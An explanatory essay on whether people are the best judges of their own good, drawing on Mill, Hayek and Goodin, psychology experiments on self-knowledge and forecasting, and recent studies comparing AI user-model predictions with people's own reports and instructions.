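# Do AI Models of Users Know Their Good Better Than They Do?

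## The claim that each person best knows their own good

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person for their own good without their agreement. A government acts paternalistically when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety, as does a doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes the other will be better off. Steering counts even when it leaves every option open. For example, an employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan but lets them opt out still changes what many of them do.

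A long-standing objection to paternalism rests on the best-judge premise, the claim that each person knows their own circumstances and good better than any outsider does. The premise was easy to accept while the outsiders were officials, clergy or neighbours, who usually knew little about the person they wanted to help. Recommender systems now rank posts, films or products for each user, and assistants are conversational AI systems that run on large language models. Both predict many choices from records of what people have done or said, sometimes more accurately than people's own descriptions of what they want. Whether this amounts to knowing what is good for someone depends on what the premise means, and its defenders have interpreted it in several ways.

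### The argument

Take Marta, who works in a hospital payroll office. The job is secure and the pension is good, and she is thinking of leaving to set up as a garden designer. Her brother thinks this is a mistake. A friend has offered to lend Marta the starting money, and the brother is considering a quiet word with the friend to stop the loan. The argument against his doing so has six premises:

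1. Marta, like any adult of ordinary understanding, knows her own circumstances and good better than any outsider does.
2. She cares more about her own good than any outsider does.
3. Whoever knows more about a matter, and cares more about getting it right, usually decides it better.
4. So an outsider who overrides her decision for her own good will usually leave her worse off.
5. Outsiders cannot reliably pick out in advance the unusual cases in which overriding would help.
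6. People should not follow a practice that usually does harm when nobody can identify the exceptions beforehand.

Conclusion: outsiders should not override an adult's decisions for that adult's own good.

The first premise is that each person is the best judge of their own good. Premise 5 gets less attention, but the argument needs it to move from "interfering usually makes things worse" to "don't interfere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who cares about results and could tell good interventions from bad ones ought sometimes to be a paternalist. A predictive system could therefore weaken the argument without refuting the first premise. Even if Marta nearly always knows best, a system might be good at flagging the few occasions when she does not.

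Opponents of paternalism also have arguments that don't assume people are the best judges of their own good. Richard Arneson, in *Paternalism* (1998), separates the practical case, that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, from the appeal to a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whatever its consequences. If Marta has such a right, her brother wrongs her even if he is correct about the garden business. Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar, lists the best-judge argument as one of four standard objections to hard paternalism, the view that outsiders may sometimes override even a voluntary and well-informed choice. Another objection on his list, that people develop by choosing for themselves, doesn't require Marta to be a good judge either.

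### Mill on knowledge and interest

The classic statement of this claim is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill limits it to adults of ordinary understanding, and to conduct that affects nobody else's interests unless they like. He argues that the individual is "the person most interested in his own well-being". Other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison, except in cases of strong personal attachment, and society's is fractional and indirect. Even ordinary people also have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be altogether wrong and, even when right, are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases.

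Marta's brother may know roughly what share of new businesses fail, but unlike her, he does not know that two colleagues have already asked her to redo their gardens, or how she feels on a Sunday evening. Mill lets him advise her, exhort her and even press his opinion on her unasked, as long as he does not interfere and she remains "the final judge".

But Mill says the strongest argument is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, the odds are that it does so wrongly and in the wrong place. He attributes this only partly to ignorance, because the majority also judges by its own tastes and disregards the pleasure or convenience of the people whose conduct it censures, as the Puritans did when they suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. An outsider with complete information about Marta could make the same mistake by working out what he would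 want in her place.

The argument relies on two claims, that people know their own good best and that they care about it most, and either could be true without the other. Marta's mother may care as much as Marta does while knowing less about the job, and a labour statistician may know far more than either of them about what garden designers earn without caring about Marta at all. In *For Your Own Good*, Judith Lichtenberg (2016) offers one's mother as an obvious counterexample to the claim about caring, but she grants that people care more about their own good than do the politicians and policymakers who would do most of the interfering. She thinks the claim about knowledge is much weaker. People may know their own feelings better than others do and still know too little about their circumstances, and self-deception, overconfidence and framing effects (choosing differently when only the wording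 of the options changes) lead them away from their own good.

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill gives the maxim that people understand their own business and interests better than the government does, and care about them more. He gives great weight to the caring, arguing that a government's access to information and its power to hire the best talent do not make up for "an inferior interest in the result". He is writing about industry and commerce, but the argument also applies to private life. An outsider who learned everything about Marta would have answered the claim about knowledge but not the claim about caring.

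In the same chapter, Mill lists exceptions, and in three of them he concedes that people can be poor judges of their own interests. The first is education. Those who most need to become wiser usually want it least, so demand for schooling doesn't show its worth: "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." The second covers young children and people who have lost their reason, for whom he writes that the foundation of the non-interference principle "breaks down entirely". He objects strongly to the Factory Acts for grouping women with children, since women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns. The third, which he applies above all to marriage, is the person who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best at some distant time. The presumption in favour of someone's judgement holds only where it rests on "actual, and especially on present, personal experience".

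His remaining exceptions are consistent with the premise. Shareholders cannot manage a large company themselves, so a public official may run it no worse than their directors do. Workers who would all prefer a nine-hour day may be unable to get one unless the law binds everybody, and such a law carries out their judgement instead of overruling it. People who give to charity are acting in someone else's interest, so how well they know their own is irrelevant.

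Mill's exception for irrevocable choices comes closest to Marta's case. She has worked in the payroll office for eleven years but has done garden design only on weekends. If the hospital would not take her back, she is making a hard-to-undo choice about a distant future she has not experienced. But Mill's remedy is to let people out of such commitments and to be slow to enforce them, not to have someone else choose.

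His distrust of general presumptions has also drawn direct criticism. Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, defends rules of thumb about what is good for people that hold broadly though not universally. A policymaker cannot know whether putting the healthier dishes at the front of a cafeteria will benefit any particular customer, but can reasonably expect it to help many and do little harm. An outsider can therefore help people like Marta on average without knowing Marta better than she knows herself. Hausman restricts the point to policies that avoid coercion, where a person whom the rule does not fit can ignore it, so it would not justify the brother's quiet word.

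### Hayek on circumstances

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the claim about knowledge a different basis. He was arguing against central economic planning, and he conceded that well-chosen experts might best command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But he argued that they lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples of people who have it are a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who lives off temporary opportunities, and an arbitrageur who gains from local differences in price. Each profits from short-lived facts that few others have noticed.

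Hayek explains that such knowledge does not reach the planner because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those particulars may decide the case. The planner also doesn't know what everyone is trying to achieve, because people pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". So decisions should rest with the person on the spot, or planners should at least make them with that person's active cooperation. Marta, for example, knows that the town's one established garden designer is about to retire, and that her manager would probably agree to a part-time year if she asked before the budget closes, and neither fact appears in tables of small-business survival rates.

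Hayek's argument covers less ground than Mill's in that it mostly concerns people's circumstances, and a person can know their circumstances better than anyone else while being confused about what they want from them. It also depends on the planner receiving information as aggregates.

### Goodin's four versions

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010), in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, distinguishes four claims that pass for the same one.

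Goodin calls the boldest version of this claim the only-judge principle: a person's interests are whatever that person says they are. On this view, Marta's brother cannot be right or wrong about her interests. He can only predict what she will say they are. People who find this attractive usually have privileged access in mind, the idea that nobody else can have Marta's thoughts or feelings. Goodin replies that having special access to your own mental states does not give you authority over what your interests are. When Marta says "Leaving is in my interest" rather than "I want to leave," she is offering other people a reason rather than making a demand, and they can treat it as a reason only if they can understand why leaving matters to her. Anyone who can understand that could also have reached a judgment about it, good or bad, before she spoke. For example, someone who knows how large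 a part hiking plays in a friend's life can conclude without asking that easy access to open country is in the friend's interest.

The sole-liability principle allows that others may judge Marta's interests better than she does, but holds that her judgement should prevail because she alone will suffer from a mistake. Goodin finds the claim that she alone will suffer false as often as not. If the garden business fails, the friend who lent the money suffers too. The principle is strong only for goods that a person cannot have without seeing them as worthwhile. Friendship is one example, since someone who makes up a quarrel solely because a lawyer advised it has not regained the friendship.

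Under the sole-responsibility principle, Marta should decide because she answers for the result. Goodin cites evidence that many people will accept a worse outcome to avoid responsibility for a bad one, so responsibility itself can skew their judgement. He adds that autonomy and self-respect are reasons to let people judge their own interests, which is different from making them do so when they would rather not.

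The remaining claim is the best-judge principle proper, an empirical generalisation that a person usually judges their own interests more accurately than anyone else would. Goodin accepts this but thinks it fails in predictable areas. Weak-willed people revise their account of their interests to match what they have done. People also reason badly about probabilities, assume that unlikely disasters will happen to somebody else, and discount their distant future. In these areas he would trust public officials who have to answer to voters, since officials have no need to excuse Marta's lapses, and they plan by averages and over long periods. This seems optimistic, because officials who lack Marta's biases can have others. The Puritans presumably felt no temptation to dance, but they were still biased against dancing.

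Of the four versions, better prediction could refute only the empirical generalisation. If Marta's interests simply are what she says they are, she remains the authority on them even when a system can predict what she will say. The principles about liability and responsibility already allow that someone else might judge better. The argument's first premise needs the empirical generalisation, which is true only as long as no outsider judges better.

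### What there is to know

Even the empirical version of the claim is vague about what each person knows best. There are at least six things Marta might know better than anyone else, and each has its own criterion for whether a prediction is right or wrong.

| What Marta might know | The question in her case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Her circumstances | How long would her savings last? | Bank records, prices, the local market |
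| Her present feelings | Does she dread Mondays? | Mainly her own sincere report |
| Her future choices | Will she resign by spring? | What she does |
| Her future satisfaction | Will she be glad a year after leaving? | How she feels then |
| Her values | Does independence matter more to her than security? | Her considered judgement, if she has one |
| Her good | Would leaving make her life go better? | Depends on what a person's good is |

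Knowing more than someone about the means to their ends need not mean knowing more about the ends. An accountant may know Marta's finances better than she does, which bears on how she should pursue her ends but not on what they should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, and strong paternalism, which may also correct the ends. Showing that Marta has misread her pension statement gives some support to weak paternalism but none to strong paternalism.

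Choices are an especially tempting proxy for what people want because they are easy to record. Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's choices are taken to show they want, from stated preference, what the person says they want in a survey, an instruction or a conversation. Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, lists the assumptions under which the two kinds of preference would match: people know the relevant facts, their preferences are stable and coherent, and they act on them. He thinks none of these assumptions is realistic. He cites a case from *On Liberty* in which a man starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill allows an officer to seize the man, since he does not want to fall into the river. His choice to cross is a poor guide to what he wants. Goodin makes the same point about smokers, whose failed attempts to quit are better evidence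 of their deeper preferences than their next cigarette is.

There may also be less to know than the table implies. Hausman stresses the finding from behavioural economics that people often construct their preferences "on the fly" when they face a choice, instead of consulting a ranking they already had. A long-standing vegetarian won't order steak, but her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might depend on who she is with or the menu's typeface. If Marta has never weighed independence against security, there may be no fact yet about which she values more, and so nothing for her brother or anyone else to know better than she does.

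The last row of the table depends on a philosophical dispute about a person's good, or well-being, meaning what makes their life go well for them. There are three main accounts.

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. On this view, Marta's question is about the sum of her feelings over the coming years. She is an authority on how she feels today, but she has to predict how she will feel in three years, and her prediction could be wrong.

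Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Most count only the desires the person would have if well informed. An outsider who has facts the person lacks could therefore judge their good better than they do, though the outsider would still have to start from what the person cares about.

On objective accounts, some things, usually including health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A wise friend might then see Marta's good more clearly than she does. But running one's own life may also be one of these goods. If it is, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a paternalistic act leaves someone better off is not a purely empirical question, because the act itself takes away part of that person's good.

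The best-judge premise is easy to confuse with first-person authority, the presumption that what a person sincerely says about their own present state of mind is true. If Marta says that she dreads Mondays, her listeners presume that she does. This presumption covers the second row of the table and perhaps part of the fifth, but not whether she would be happier designing gardens, and still less whether she would be better off. A doctor can accept a patient's report of pain without question and still think the patient's plan for treating it is a bad one. The best-judge premise is also comparative, so it could be true even if people misdescribed their own feelings fairly often, as long as everyone else did worse. Philosophers dispute whether first-person authority comes from better evidence about oneself or from the fact that people partly settle their attitudes by making up their minds.

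### The challenge from user models

Doubts about the premise are older than computers. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, thought it very doubtful that social progress would make consumers better judges than government of the goods they need, because invention was making the appliances of life more elaborate and complicated. Sidgwick worried about people's knowledge of the goods, while the newer worry is that other parties might come to know people better than they know themselves.

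A user model is a system's representation of a person, built from behaviour or conversation and used to predict what the person will do or to tailor what they see. A recommender system typically logs what each user clicks, watches, skips and buys. It uses this log, and the logs of users with similar histories, to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each new item, and ranks the items accordingly. An assistant works from what the user writes, and some keep notes between conversations, so that advice in June can draw on a complaint from January. A video platform might start offering Marta films about self-employment before she has mentioned the idea to anyone. An assistant that has helped her draft emails to her manager for a year has a fuller record of her bad weeks than she could remember.

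Systems like these differ from the outsider in the old argument. Mill's outsider applies general presumptions to a stranger. A user model also draws on general patterns, learned from millions of other people, but it corrects them with one person's history. Hayek's planner sees aggregates that omit the particulars, while a user model can keep many of them, at least those that leave a trace in a log or a message. The retiring competitor and the budget deadline will be among them if Marta has typed them somewhere.

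If a system forecasts what Marta will choose, or how she will feel about it afterwards, more accurately than she can, an outsider knows something important about her better than she does. If that holds across enough of the table, the empirical generalisation fails, and the practical case against paternalism loses its first premise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that AI does weaken this premise. Defenders can reply that the interest half still holds, because a company that runs a user model may want Marta's attention or her subscription more than it wants her to be content in her work. They can also ask which row the forecast belongs to. A system that predicts in January that Marta will still be in the payroll office in June could be right because the job suits her or because she was too afraid to leave.

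## Experiments on how well people know themselves

If Marta is still in the payroll office in June and a friend asks her why, she will have an answer ready. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested answers like hers against experimental evidence about what causes people's choices. They have also tested people's forecasts of their own feelings and descriptions of their own character. This work is the main basis, apart from any evidence about computers, for doubting that people are the best judges of their own good. Later studies have weakened some of these doubts.

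### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

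People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's filthy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moved the readers said they were, yet 86% of those who had read the passage thought it had increased the scene's impact.

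Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by picking a plausible cause, based on theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. People might credit a stocking's sheerness rather than its place on a table because only sheerness seems a plausible reason to like it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider who holds the same theories should explain a person's choices about as well as the person does.

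Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other women, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. For intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' correlations were only −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate as the readers' accounts on these three ratings.

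If outsiders explain people's choices as accurately as the people themselves do, that refutes the claim that people know their own reasons better, but it gives outsiders no reason to take over. Marta's brother would explain her decision to stay using the same theories she does. Only the experimenters knew why the shoppers had favoured one pair of stockings, because they had laid out the pairs and counted the choices. A platform that varies the order of its items and logs the clicks is in much the same position.

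Nisbett and Wilson pointed out weaknesses in their own evidence. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And an influence can matter without being the main one. In one study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the rate at which students later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. A student who said Tide came to mind because their mother used it may well have named another real influence.

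In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the data could reflect cues about which answers the experimenters wanted. Others reanalysed the job-applicant study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. Wilson later narrowed the claim, conceding in 2002 that people have privileged access to the cause of a response when the conscious self causes it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, 2003). According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), the stocking study concerns only what caused the shoppers' decisions, so it leaves open how well they knew the act of deciding itself.

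The 1977 paper also supports the best-judge premise more than its reputation suggests. It grants that people have a great deal of private knowledge, including their own history, what they are attending to and what they are currently sensing. It says almost all psychologists and philosophers would agree that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than an observer does. Mill's claim was about people's knowledge of their own feelings and circumstances, and most of it is consistent with what the paper grants.

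### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed that shoppers were wrong as a group, but not which individuals were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify the individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give the person the photograph they had rejected.

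Participants immediately spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). The total was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. Most explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some reasons could only apply to the wrong face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photo. In a few cases, people gave reasons that fit their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling.

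This effect is known as choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) reports that other researchers have extended it to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements. The paper links confident invented reasons to decisions that rest on weak internal signals. This fits the experiment with faces, where people chose between two strangers in a few seconds with nothing at stake, and so had little to remember. Marta would notice if someone swapped her career for another, but a year later she might still give reasons for having stayed that played no part in her decision.

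### A test that favours the chooser

The most thorough recent test reached the opposite conclusion. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. Participants in the main experiments each made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

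The correlation between the two averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home-rental studies and 0.57 for films. About half of the home-renters had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding those people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate in describing their method. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination of shortcuts right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

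Morris and colleagues then showed each chooser's decisions to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the first result. Their average guess for the correlation was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher, so the field seems to have taken the 1977 lesson too far.

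Both sets of results can be right. The 2025 participants reported on attributes that the experimenters had listed, and they knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose. The shoppers were unaware of an influence they would have found absurd. Marta can probably say that her pension matters more to her than her commute, but she is less likely to know whether it mattered that she heard about the loan on a bad Monday.

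The 2025 study judged people's self-knowledge against a model fitted to each person's choices, so wherever the person and the model disagreed, the researchers counted the person as wrong. The study shows that people know their own weights better than another human who watches them choose, but it could not have shown that they know them better than the model does.

### Forecasting feelings

Marta also has to predict how she would feel as a garden designer, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) note that until the 1990s, nearly all research on prediction was about how well people could foresee outside events or their own behaviour. Later studies found many errors in how people predict their feelings. People overestimated how unhappy a bad test result, a disability or a missed promotion would make them, and how happy they would be after winning a prize or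 starting a relationship. Researchers call this the impact bias, the tendency to expect an event to affect one's feelings more strongly or for longer than it does.

A standard example is *Immune neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), which asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to leave them much less happy for several years. But among former assistant professors who had already been through the decision, those who had been refused were not reliably less happy than those who had won tenure. The paper's explanation is that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news. The forecasts and the later reports came from different people, so the study did not compare any one academic's prediction with how that person later felt.

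Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) traced a large part of such errors to the way researchers asked the questions. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) summarises their argument that people predict their reaction to an event quite accurately, but look wrong because the standard questionnaires compare their predictions with their feelings in general. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant professor how happy she would be if she were refused tenure. She naturally answers with the refusal in mind. Three years after a refusal, the researcher asks how happy she is, and her answer also reflects her new job, her children and the weather. If the researcher had asked how she felt about the refusal, she might have said "terrible", as she forecast.

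Wilson and Gilbert defended the original finding in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), and the 2022 paper still describes the matter as debated. For the best-judge premise, though, it matters what the person needs to predict. On a hedonist account of a person's good, Marta needs to know how happy she will be overall. If she decides by imagining only the thrill of leaving, she could predict that thrill correctly and still be misled. Levine's argument supports people's ability to predict their reactions, but it does not show that they foresee how their lives will feel overall.

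Work since 2020 has mostly found smaller and less uniform errors. In an experiment reported in *Be optimistic or be cautious* (2022), participants offered to split a resource with another person and predicted how they would feel if the offer was accepted or refused. Those whose offer was accepted had predicted a positive feeling of 6.94 and reported 6.34. Those whose offer was refused had predicted a negative feeling of 6.01 and reported 5.52. Participants knew which outcome would please them but overestimated how strongly they would feel by about half a point. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) found the same tendency to overestimate when people predicted their reactions to virtual-reality scenes and then experienced them. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) describes the findings as inconsistent, because some studies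 have found underestimates and others accurate forecasts. It adds that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses had focused on inaccuracy, with words like "error" and "bias" in their titles.

How bad the errors look also depends on the measure. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (2021) distinguishes absolute accuracy, the gap between the forecast and the later feeling, from relative accuracy, the correlation between the two. A person who rates every future pleasure a point too high has poor absolute accuracy but perfect relative accuracy. Relative accuracy usually matters most for choosing between two jobs, since Marta needs to know which one she would like more. Absolute accuracy matters when a gain costs money. If she overrates how much happier gardening would make her, she may give up too much of her pension for it.

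The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) studied medical students ranking hospital training programmes and people choosing colleges, candidates and whether to travel during the pandemic. They said they relied more on forecasts of how intense their feelings would be than on how often or how long they would have them, and they forecast intensity most accurately. The medical students who forecast it better were more satisfied with their programmes several months later.

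### Asking someone who has been there

None of this shows that an outsider would predict Marta's feelings better than she would. Two 2009 experiments by Gilbert and colleagues came closer to showing this, and *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes their results at length. In the first, according to Time, 33 undergraduate women each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and the analysis covers 25 of these predictions. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that knowing the other woman's reaction roughly halved the error in these predictions.

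In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel after a fellow student evaluated them. Those who knew how someone else had felt after an evaluation predicted more accurately than those who previewed the evaluation. But when the women rated the two kinds of information after their dates, 75% thought the profile would have given them the more accurate forecast, and 84% thought so about a future date with a different man. *Extreme updating*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes these figures from the paper.

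The women made the forecasts themselves. The stranger supplied evidence but had no say in what anyone did, so the experiment supports telling Marta what former payroll clerks think of garden design, but gives little support for deciding in her place. Another objection in the forum discussion is that a short profile gives little idea of what a date will be like, which makes imagination look worse than it would with fuller information. One commenter cites an older finding that women's judgements of a man's looks move towards another woman's opinion. If so, the stranger's rating may have partly caused the enjoyment it predicted. A recommender system that tells people what they will like could have the same effect.

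Gilbert and colleagues caution that asking others works better when people differ little and imagine their own reactions badly, and worse when people differ a lot and imagine well. They say there is no way to know which case is more common in everyday life. Most people would probably react alike to a rude evaluation, but a job is harder to judge from someone else's experience, because what Marta loves about gardens might bore the next person. There is little follow-up work, but it is consistent. Researchers on a project funded by the National Science Foundation report that people in a Korean sample also made too little use of other people's experience, and that a stranger's report was as useful as a friend's, although people expected the friend's to be better.

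Walsh and Ayton (2009) cite work in which exercises that drew people's attention to how they adapt reduced their overestimates of the impact of illness. People can therefore sometimes correct this error when prompted, without anyone overruling them.

### Traits that others see better

Other people sometimes judge a person's traits more accurately than the person does. For *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Simine Vazire (2010) had 165 people rate their own personalities, had friends and strangers rate them too, and compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in laboratory tests. People judged their own anxiety and related traits best, while their friends were better judges of their intellect. All three groups judged extraversion about equally well. Vazire's explanation is that outsiders cannot easily see anxiety, and that people find it hard to be objective about their own desirable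 traits.

Later studies of abilities fit this pattern only in part. *Believing in one's abilities* (2022) reviews studies in which peers or friends often judged a person's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person did. People and those who knew them both had some insight into numerical ability and creativity. People knew more than others did about their own interpersonal abilities and self-understanding. For some other abilities, neither group had much insight.

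Individuals also differ in how well they know their own habits. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) compared what people believed about their typical behaviour with unobtrusive audio recordings of their daily lives. Those whose beliefs matched the recordings more closely had better relationships, according to people who knew them.

A friend might therefore be right that Marta is cleverer with words than she thinks and would be good at writing proposals for clients. That is relevant to her prospects (the first row of the earlier table), but it doesn't show how much a life of writing proposals would be worth to her. She may also know better than the friend how anxious an irregular income would make her.

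### What the designs could and could not detect

| What people judged | Evidence | What the researchers scored it against | How outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of their choices | Nisbett and Wilson; Morris and colleagues | Effects of experimental changes; weights fitted to choices | Tied in 1977, did worse in 2025 |
| Which option they chose | Johansson and colleagues | The photograph they pointed to | No outsider took part |
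| Future feelings | Tenure and speed-dating studies | Later reports of feeling | A stranger's report beat a profile and photograph |
| Traits and abilities | Vazire; *Believing in one's abilities* | Behaviour and tests | Better on intellect, worse on anxiety |
| Present feelings | No direct test | No independent measure | Unknown |
| Values | No direct test | No agreed measure | Unknown |

These experiments don't test whether people know their present feelings, because they rely on people's reports of those feelings. Gilbert and colleagues judged how well a woman had predicted her enjoyment of a date by comparing her prediction with her own rating afterwards. Researchers who doubted that rating would also lose their evidence of the forecasting error. The finding that people forecast badly therefore depends on treating them as authorities on what they feel now.

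One experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe comes close to testing how well people know their own pain. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues (1969) gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it. The experimenters told some that the research was very important and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. Those given the weaker reason learned faster the second time and had weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Either they misreported their pain or their skin was a poor guide to it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even brain scans for pain depend on researchers having matched earlier scans to what people said they felt.

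The experiments also don't measure values, but for a different reason. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers inferred the weights from people's choices, which may not reflect their values. Someone who says that quiet matters most but keeps picking the homes with the best kitchens is scored as reporting inaccurately, even if they reported their values accurately and chose badly by their own standards. None of these studies let an outsider choose for someone and then tracked how that person's life went, which is the subject of the fourth premise of the argument against paternalism.

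## Experiments comparing people's reports with AI predictions

In most of the psychology experiments, the outsider was a person, such as an observer, a friend, or a woman who had already been on the date. Over the past decade or so, researchers have used software as the outsider. If software can predict Marta's choices more accurately than one could from her own account of herself, it is a stronger challenge to the best-judge premise than her brother is. How strong depends on the criterion the predictions are judged against, which in nearly all of these experiments came from the person being predicted.

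### Facebook Likes and personality

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), the best-known early comparison, used data on 86,220 Facebook volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A model predicted each volunteer's personality from the pages that person had Liked, and some of the volunteers' Facebook friends judged them on a short questionnaire. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. According to Stanford University (2015), the model needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

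This test compares the model with the volunteers' companions. It could not have shown that the model knew the volunteers better than they knew themselves, because it treated their self-ratings as correct. A wife who correctly judged her husband to be lazier than he admitted would have received a lower score.

The second test used criteria from outside the questionnaire, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's personality scores predicted these better than the friends' scores did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. But the volunteers had rated their personalities, not the outcomes themselves. Most people who take drugs know that they do, for example, but the test didn't compare the model's guess about a volunteer's drug use with the volunteer's own answer.

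### Choices against instructions

An AI agent acting for someone can learn what they want from their instructions or their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which works better. They recruited American adults online and analysed responses from 267, after excluding people whose instructions were useless or contained pasted text.

Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. They had at least a minute to write, and could still view their 13 choices on the screen. Finally, they made 13 more choices between new but similar lotteries. Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict this second set, one using only the person's first 13 choices and the other using only the person's instructions.

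Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either their own or an agent's. They did not know that the researchers would score the agents against the participants' second set of choices, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

The agent with the choices matched 74% of the later choices and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so most of each agent's success came from guesses it would have made about anybody. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which Ellis and Huang fitted to the same 13 choices, did as well as the AI, at 75%.

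The agent did as well with just two observed choices as with the written instructions, if the choices came from the harder questions. With two choices from the easy questions, it reached only 68%. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, so a person's answer reveals little about that person in particular.

To find out why participants' own instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices. An agent given Claude's instructions matched people's choices 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the agent given the 13 choices. Written instructions can therefore carry the information in the choices, and participants had left some of it out. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance"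 far more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value" more often.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. Some participants may have been in a hurry, since a bonus of a few dollars is only a modest incentive to describe one's attitude to risk carefully. The quality of the writing also mattered when AI wrote the instructions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own.

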